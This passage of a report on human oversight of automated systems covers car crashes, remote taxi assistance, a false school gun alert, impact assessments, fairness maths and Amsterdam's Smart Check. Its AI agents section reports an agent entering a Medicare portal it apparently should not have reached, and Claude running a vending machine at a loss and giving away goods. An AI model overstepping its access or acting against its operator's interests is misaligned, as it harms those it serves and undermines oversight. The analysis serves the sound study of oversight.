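| 1.5 seconds | It changed back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay, during which it held back from braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
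| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It had no category for a pedestrian away from a crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

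The car therefore travelled about 110 metres after its sensors first detected Herzberg, but only about four metres after the alarm sounded. Nobody can respond to an alarm in 0.2 seconds, so the operator could have helped only by noticing Herzberg before it sounded. The investigators thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the car's operator had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again only in the last second.

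Investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the main cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was more than a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had chosen a design in which one bored person was the only protection against a known weakness.

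After the crash, Uber removed the delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. The first two changes made software, rather than the human operator, responsible for the last second before a collision.

### Remote staff in driverless taxis

Driverless taxis still get help from remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Letters from other companies describe similar arrangements with different limits.

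| Company | What remote staff can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice when it requests help | They cannot steer, brake or accelerate |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | The software can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Waymo | Answer a car's questions and suggest a path | The software can reject the advice |
| Tesla | Give advice, move a car a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it | They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and drive at up to 10 mph |

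Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. In February the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and an agent replies within seconds. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and it resolves most requests before anyone answers. Waymo states in its letter that the requests are not designed for avoiding collisions, which the car must do alone.

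The collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, shows this division of labour. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit a student crossing the road. A remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries. The agent's actions were useful, but they came after the impact and so could not have prevented it.

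The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* emphasises transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds on average. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres during the shorter delay and 3.5 during the longer one. It travels further while an agent reads and answers the request, covering almost 14 metres every second.

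#### When every car asks at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and left groups of Waymo cars standing at junctions. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the surge in requests overwhelmed the remote staff.

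If 1,000 cars each needed 30 seconds of an agent's time and all 70 agents could help, the last car would wait about seven minutes. A company that plans its staffing around an average day will have too few people when an emergency leaves many cars needing help at once.

Outsiders cannot judge how close to this limit the companies normally run, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo argued that disclosing the figure would help its competitors, and that the figure means little because its cars resolve most requests themselves. The second point is fair, but the company could report how often an agent's answer changed what a car did. To address the concern about competitors, a regulator could collect the numbers without publishing them.

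#### A wrong answer from the person

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

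The car was stationary and could have waited, so speed was not the problem. The software had made the right decision, and the reviewer overturned it. The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a car whose software cannot determine whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting a reviewer's answer. A safer design would require a second confirmation before a car moves off near a school bus, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a needless wait would delay the car by a minute.

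Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. The investigators placed the agent in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff, which has drawn criticism, does not explain this case. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, all with human drivers as far as the account indicates.

#### What regulators require

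No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States, according to Markey's office. California has gone further than any other state. Its new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. If officials close off an emergency zone electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency provisions.

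These time limits apply to events that last minutes and in which a person can still affect the outcome, such as a fire or a road closure, and not to collisions.

The DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, can also restrict a whole fleet. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several drove into an active construction closure and one tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures. Waymo has paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and must show that its cars can handle such hazards before they return to California's freeways.

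Waymo reports that over 270 million miles, up to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. If the figures are right, the cars are much safer on average, but they can still be dangerous in construction zones, which make up a small share of those miles. An official who reads incident reports can notice that pattern and keep the fleet out of those zones.

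### When stopping is dangerous

The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system safely, which is possible only if there is a safe condition to halt it in. Engineers call this a safe state. For driverless vehicles, the usual term is "minimal risk condition", which typically means parked at the side of the road. The companies told Markey that their vehicles are designed to pull over by themselves if they lose contact with remote staff.

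A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane has not reached a safe state. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes unplanned stops in San Francisco that blocked lanes for minutes to hours. In August 2023, Cruise cars obstructed emergency crews. Companies must now report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it, including whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle.

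Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later told the federal safety regulator that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was pulling the car out of traffic. The car should have stayed where it was, but a car stopped on a railway crossing should move, so a single rule for stopping cannot cover both cases.

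| System | What a plain stop could do | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Leave a car in a traffic lane, perhaps in front of an ambulance | Pull over, once the car has checked that nobody is underneath or beside it |
| AI that adjusts a power grid | Leave supply and demand unbalanced, which can cause a blackout | Return to conventional controls, and disconnect some areas only to save the rest |
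| Insulin pump that sets its own doses | End the supply of insulin, which becomes dangerous within hours | Return to a fixed rate set in advance, and pause when blood sugar is too low |

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so operators can switch off an AI system but must keep the grid running. Protective equipment disconnects faulty lines in a fraction of a second, much faster than any person could. People have more time to act before a failure spreads, if they know about it. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise how serious the situation had become. A stop button would not have helped them, because they did not know they needed to act. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

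In a hospital, the right fallback depends on the drug as well as the machine. A nurse who suspects that a pump is giving too much of a painkiller can usually stop it and check on the patient. But if the pump is delivering a drug that keeps up blood pressure, stopping it may kill the patient within minutes. She needs a second pump ready, or a setting that holds the last safe dose while she looks for the fault.

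A stop button is therefore only the last part of a plan. The plan must establish beforehand who may order a stop, how that person will learn that one is necessary, what the system will do afterwards, and who will take over its work. It also needs testing under realistic conditions, because a fallback to manual control fails if nobody on shift remembers how to do the job.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

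Alarm systems seem better suited to human review than cars because a person can look at an image in a few seconds, but review does not always prevent mistakes. On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a student who had been eating crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though several people had reviewed the image.

Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice. Software made by Omnilert to search the school's camera images for guns flagged the crumpled Doritos bag he had been holding. Omnilert said its review team had checked the image and passed it to the school district's safety staff within seconds. The staff found no weapon and cancelled the alert.

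The principal did not know about the cancellation. She reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. They found no gun and showed him the picture that had set off the alarm.

Omnilert's team reviewed the alert and missed the software's error, which the district's staff caught in a separate review. The process still failed because the correction did not reach everyone who had received the alert. An override usually changes a record in the system, but by then the principal was acting on the alert she had already seen, and cancelling the record could not undo her phone call.

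Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, prioritizing safety and rapid human verification. That is true only of the part that ended when the district marked the alert as resolved. The outcome that mattered for Allen was whether armed officers came, and no step in the process made that depend on the result of the review.

A real gunman may shoot someone while staff wait for confirmation. But the district's staff were already looking at the image, so a short wait would probably have been enough. The district could have sent unconfirmed alerts only to reviewers, or required the principal and the school's officer to check the alert's status before calling for support. A cancellation should also go to everyone who received the alert, by a route at least as fast and noticeable as the first message, and to the police dispatcher if anyone has called the police.

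### Weapons

The same conflict between speed and judgement arises when a machine selects targets. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, except for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Many governments and campaigners prefer the stricter standard of "meaningful human control". Definitions vary, but they usually require a person to understand the weapon and the situation, and to limit the weapon's targets, area and time of operation. People exercise most of that control over a missile defence system before an attack. Leaving the choice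 to a machine is much harder to defend when the target is a person and there is time for someone to look.

International talks have not settled which standard should apply. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress towards an agreement, with the United States and Russia among those against. A group of government experts in Geneva does the detailed work and was due to report on the elements of a possible agreement to a treaty review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. More than a decade of discussion before that conference had produced no binding treaty.

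### AI agents

AI agents are difficult to review for a different reason. They take many steps in a short time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Suppose an office's agents take 4,000 steps a day, such as opening files, sending messages and changing records. A person who spent ten seconds approving each step would need more than 11 hours a day. She would soon approve most of them without looking, and the agents would lose the speed that made them worth using.

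Approving steps one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. In a 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to staff who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. A reviewer approving each discount separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them. A later version running a machine at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a games console, which a reviewer would easily have stopped. An owner could therefore let the agent make small sales, require approval for expensive items, and check the accounts daily.

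Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people, and add that many agents do not count as high-risk. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact.

In 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident shows why limits on access matter. A request to open a web page looks much the same whether or not the agent should be there, so a reviewer checking thousands of requests could easily approve one that should be refused. The agent's operator can withhold logins, block connections to outside systems and require a person's approval before the agent enters a new system. The portal's owner can limit how many records one account may open, which protects patients even if the operator has been careless.

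## Checks before a system is used

Before an AI agent starts work, its operator has to decide which systems the agent may enter. An impact assessment, also normally done before use, is a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights or safety. A test runs the system on a set of cases and counts its mistakes. A benefits office needs both for a fraud tool, because neither accuracy nor a sound legal basis guarantees the other.

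### Four impact assessments

| Instrument | Who completes it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | An organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | The purpose, the legal basis, the data, and reasons why the use is necessary and proportionate | Risks and countermeasures, and a duty to consult the data protection authority if the risk stays high |
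| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems | How and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it affects and who will oversee it | Risks to rights, a plan for when things go wrong, and a notice to the authority |
| HUDERIA | Any organisation that chooses to | The context, and the views of people the system may affect | Graded risks and a plan to reduce them |
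| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Answers to about 100 questions, most of them scored | An impact level from I to IV, which determines the department's duties |

The GDPR has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2018. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, lists what a DPIA must contain: how the algorithm works, its purpose and legal basis, tests of necessity and proportionality, and an estimate of the risks. The organisation must also ask its data protection officer for advice. DPIAs vary a great deal because there is no standard form.

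Article 27 of the AI Act requires a FRIA from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often the system will be used, the groups of people affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. If a DPIA already covers some of this, the FRIA adds to it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*.

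A benefits office could complete the assessment's section on oversight by writing that an official reviews every flag. That would be true of the office with 1,200 flags a week, but it would omit that each official has six minutes per flag. A useful answer would include the time per case, the information on the reviewer's screen and the share of wrong flags that reviewers caught in a trial. The Act also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, so an office might copy answers from one with twice the staff.

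The EU's AI Office must supply a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in mid-2026, and deployers have until December 2027 to comply. *AI Impact Assessment Template*, written after the postponement by the software vendor Aona AI, describes the official template as still in development. Several unofficial methods already exist. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire with a matrix and tries the method on a loan system. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes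 the main elements of a model template.

HUDERIA is a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted it in November 2024. An organisation first examines the context to see how much assessment the system needs, then consults people the system may affect, grades the possible harms and plans how to reduce them. The grade depends on how serious a harm would be, how many people it would reach, how likely it is and whether it is reversible. Grading requires judgement, so two careful assessors may grade the same harm differently.

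Canada's questionnaire gives each system a risk score. Some answers add points for risk, for example if a decision is hard to reverse. Others earn credit for precautions such as consultation and data quality checks. If a department earns at least 80% of the available credit, its risk score falls by 15%. A score up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III and anything higher at level IV.

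A system with a risk score of 58% would be at level III, where a human must make the final decision. The discount for precautions would lower it to level II, where the software may decide alone. A department can in effect avoid human review by taking precautions, even if they don't replace what a reviewer would do, such as phoning a claimant. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers.

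### What the provider must show

An office usually assesses a product that somebody else built. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the EU market. The assessment checks the system against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on it, as makers of toys and medical devices do.

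Most providers of Annex III systems assess the systems themselves. But an outside body must assess remote biometric systems, such as the police camera, if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards or if those standards do not exist yet.

Self-assessment is harder when a provider lacks technical details about part of its own product. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but the company behind the language model may not disclose the technical details needed to prove it. The employer then has even less information with which to oversee the system. The researchers turned the legal duties into a checklist of questions, which helps a provider identify missing information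 but cannot force the other company to supply it.

Providers were supposed to have harmonised standards to work from. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, had gone to the Commission but not yet to public enquiry, when national bodies comment. The draft on human oversight, logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, was also unfinished at the start of 2026. Until a standard is in force, each provider has to work out for itself how to prove that people can oversee its system effectively.

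Even a good standard will cover only the product, so the deployer has to provide evidence that officials in a particular office will have time to read the explanations on their screens.

### How well organisations assess their systems

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries for its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education.

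FRA held the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the FRIA duty applies, so these organisations were not breaking it. Some of them asked for templates and training. More worryingly, they relied heavily on human oversight to address the risks they had noticed, although FRA says it cannot be the only solution. An organisation that answers every risk in its assessment with human review is assuming that the review works, when the assessment should test whether it does.

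Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) are a fairer test of how organisations behave once they have a duty. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for every impact assessment of algorithms they had used since January 2022 to detect fraud or profile people's risk in welfare and enforcement.

| Municipality | Result of the request |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen, Utrecht | Supplied documents, on 11 algorithms in total |
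| Almere, Eindhoven | Said they used no such algorithms |
| Tilburg | Had no impact assessments, although it used algorithms that the request covered |
| Breda, The Hague, Rotterdam | Answered too late for the study |

A late answer does not prove that an assessment is missing, and Bits of Freedom campaigns against much of this technology. But the documents that arrived had specific faults. Some omitted the data protection officer's opinion or mixed it into the text, so a reader could not tell whether the officer thought the system was lawful. Several gave a weak legal basis or none. In the minutes of an ethics discussion about one anti-poverty project, Amsterdam's staff acknowledged that they were still looking for a legal basis and were ahead of the legislature. The city should have paused the project until they found one.

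None of the 11 algorithms made decisions without a person, but Bagchi doubts that this protects people much, because of automation bias.

FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. The AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documents they need and, in some situations, lets them request technical tests of a system. These powers are more useful than another form to fill in, but an equality body with no engineers will struggle to use them. Outside scrutiny also fits Green's argument that agencies should have to justify their systems in public.

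### Why a system cannot be fair in every sense

When an office reports in an assessment that it found no bias in its software, the result means little unless the office also reports how it measured bias, because a system can pass one reasonable test and fail another.

Suppose software flags claims that may contain errors. Four quantities describe its performance for any group of claimants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group whose claims really contain errors.
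- *TPR*, the true-positive rate, is the share of claims with errors that the software flags.
- *FPR*, the false-positive rate, is the share of correct claims that it flags.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right.

Once three of these are known, the fourth is fixed:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the software correctly flags *p* × TPR × *N* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people with correct claims, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the false-positive rate.

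Suppose the software checks two groups of 1,000 people, A and B. In each group, it finds 60% of the errors and 60% of its flags are right, but errors are twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Claims with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 40 |
| People with correct claims | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |

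An official who reads the flags would find them equally reliable for both groups. But someone in group A who filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as someone in group B who did the same. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this formula to show that this conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly or never finds an error.

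The office can choose which inequality to accept. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 4.4% while keeping 60% of the group's flags right would mean finding only 27% of its errors, or 53 instead of 120. Better software might reach that rate and still find 60% of the errors in group A, but flags would then be more reliable in group A, where 77% would be right, than in group B, where 60% would be.

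The false-positive rate matters most to a claimant who has done nothing wrong, while an official deciding how seriously to take a flag mainly needs to know how reliable it is. Base rates are also difficult to establish because nobody observes them directly. If investigators have searched one group more thoroughly for years, the records will show more errors in that group even if its members make no more than anyone else.

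Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act calls for avoiding discrimination but sets no measurable standard of fairness. They propose that companies publish their chosen fairness measures each year, broken down by group, with outside audits. Publication would help because a company could no longer choose a flattering measure without anyone noticing. A single legal measure for all systems would be a mistake, because wrongly flagging someone for fraud and missing a cancer harm people in different ways.

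### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model about as thoroughly as any public body has, and made much of the evidence public. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model to select benefit applications for investigation. Caseworkers were selecting them by hand, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

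The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

#### The paperwork

The city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The plan also included strong human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff would get training and written instructions on automation bias.

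In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to Smart Check. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. These changes dealt with the risk of bias and left the proportionality objection largely unanswered.

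The DPIA was weak on the same point. Bagchi notes that it cited a general duty to check whether people qualify for benefits as its legal basis, but conceded that the law only outlines this duty. The city's documents also stated that 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete. A better form might have prevented many of these errors without scoring anyone, and a test of necessity should have compared that option with scoring applicants.

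#### The first bias test

Amsterdam tried its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, gives figures for the original model in its analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
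|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Under the formula, that difference meant the measures were bound to conflict.

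The city adopted the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, but it made the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the third measure, and about 70% more likely on the fourth, which measures the risk to someone who had done nothing wrong.

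The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before replacing them. Their bias was the opposite of the system's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

#### Correcting the model

To remove the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with Western nationalities and less to those involving people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite for cases that had not deserved investigation. The model then learned a weaker link between foreign nationality and error.

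This worked on the chosen measure, making Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city's internal tests showed a 20% gain in accuracy. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the groups in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for parents. Anyone who tests only the groups they are worried about can miss harm to others.

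#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the old process, although the city had wanted it to flag fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

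The city gives a more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If they did not, as Lighthouse Reports states, nobody could compare the two methods directly, which makes both sources' conclusions about performance less certain.

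The training data is one likely cause of the extra flags. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If a model flags 60% of applications with errors and 30% of correct ones, two thirds of its flags will be right when half of all applications contain errors, but only about 13% will be right when 7% do. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have dealt with the extra flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

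Chance may account for some of it. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear almost one time in five even if the model treated men and women alike. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, which have the same ratio, it would appear about one time in thirty. Before a pilot, a city therefore needs to work out how many cases are required to detect the bias it fears. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. That would have given firmer results, but it would also have led to more wrongful investigations unless the city returned to testing without consequences.

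#### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because he could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city and former head of Bits of Freedom, had argued all along that no technical correction could make profiling welfare applicants legitimate. In his view, the tests only delayed a decision the city should have made on principle. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers. The city went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased, and made no systematic attempt to correct the bias.

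De Zwart and Chen both have a point, but they are answering different questions. De Zwart's objection is about whether the city should score applicants at all, which the council had little chance to debate because it heard about the pilot only in the month set for its launch. Chen is concerned with which of two flawed methods harms fewer people, and the pilot was too small and too poorly matched to settle that. Before the pilot, the city had promised better detection, fewer needless investigations and more equal treatment. It learned that it could not support those promises by measuring the pilot's results, not from the earlier assessments, and it had an official who was willing to stop.

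### Testing language models on privacy norms

Smart Check produced one kind of output, so the city could count its errors. A language model that drafts letters or summarises files can make many kinds of mistake. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to look for some of them.

CIMemories, which Mireshghallah and colleagues published in November 2025, tests whether a model that remembers personal facts reveals them only when appropriate. Each invented user has more than 100 facts, such as health problems and debts. The model carries out tasks for which some facts are necessary and others inappropriate. For example, a letter to a landlord may need to mention income but not a diagnosis. The worst models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed 0.1% after one task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the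 same prompts five times. Newer models may do better, but these results show why one attempt at each task is not enough to judge a system.

PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, found that models that could correctly say whether it was acceptable to share a piece of information still leaked such information when they acted as a user's assistant. GPT-4 did so in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. A model that passes a written test on data protection could therefore still disclose a claimant's illness in an email to her employer.

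A high score on either benchmark would not show that a benefits office was acting lawfully. The office needs a legal basis for each use of data, however carefully the model handles private information. The researchers set the answers to the test cases in advance, but many legal disputes are about whether an intrusion is proportionate, which depends on local law and on facts that may be missing from the file. The benchmarks also don't test the official who reads the draft.

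An office can run the complete system on past cases, with its own documents, instructions and access limits. Its officials should review the output at their normal pace, and none of it should reach a claimant. The test would help the office estimate how often the software is wrong and how often staff notice, which are the two most important figures for its impact assessment.

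## Checks while a system is in use

The two main figures from a trial are how often the software is wrong and how often staff notice. Both start to go out of date once real use begins, because the provider updates the software, claimants' working patterns change, experienced officials leave and the backlog grows. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An agency therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers achieve, as well as proof that it appointed and trained them.

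### What an agency can learn from its records

| Measure | What it can help an agency find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of outputs and decisions | A sudden rise in flags, or an official who approves everything | A click on "approve" looks the same whether or not she read the file |
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have checked the facts | A file can stay open while the official does something else |
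| Override rate | Offices that differ sharply from others using the same software | Good and bad review can produce the same rate |
| Outcomes by group | Errors that fall more heavily on some people | The answer depends on the fairness measure |
| Complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test for | People rarely complain about software they have not heard of |
| Reversals on appeal | Decisions that were wrong on the facts | Most people who lose out may never appeal |

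The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For a system like the police camera, the logs must cover when it was running, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. The minimum storage period of six months may be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year, so a benefits office should keep its logs until no appeal is possible. It should also record what the official had on her screen, because otherwise nobody can later work out what she based her decision on.

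The measures are more useful together. Suppose officials approve a typical flag in 50 seconds, and the office's phone records show calls to only 2% of flagged claimants. If the office promised in its impact assessment that an official would phone the claimant before stopping a payment, the assessment is no longer accurate, although neither figure proves that any particular decision was wrong.

Reversals on appeal come closest to a count of errors. To estimate the errors that are never appealed, the office can draw 200 closed cases at random and ask an experienced official to decide them again without seeing the software's flag or the first decision. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 67 hours. The sample should include claims the software did not flag, because these may include overpayments, which claimants do not appeal.

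### Why an override rate proves little

Two offices can have the same override rate even though one reviews well and the other badly.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong flags overturned | 18 | 10 |
| Correct flags overturned | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags left in place | 2 | 190 |

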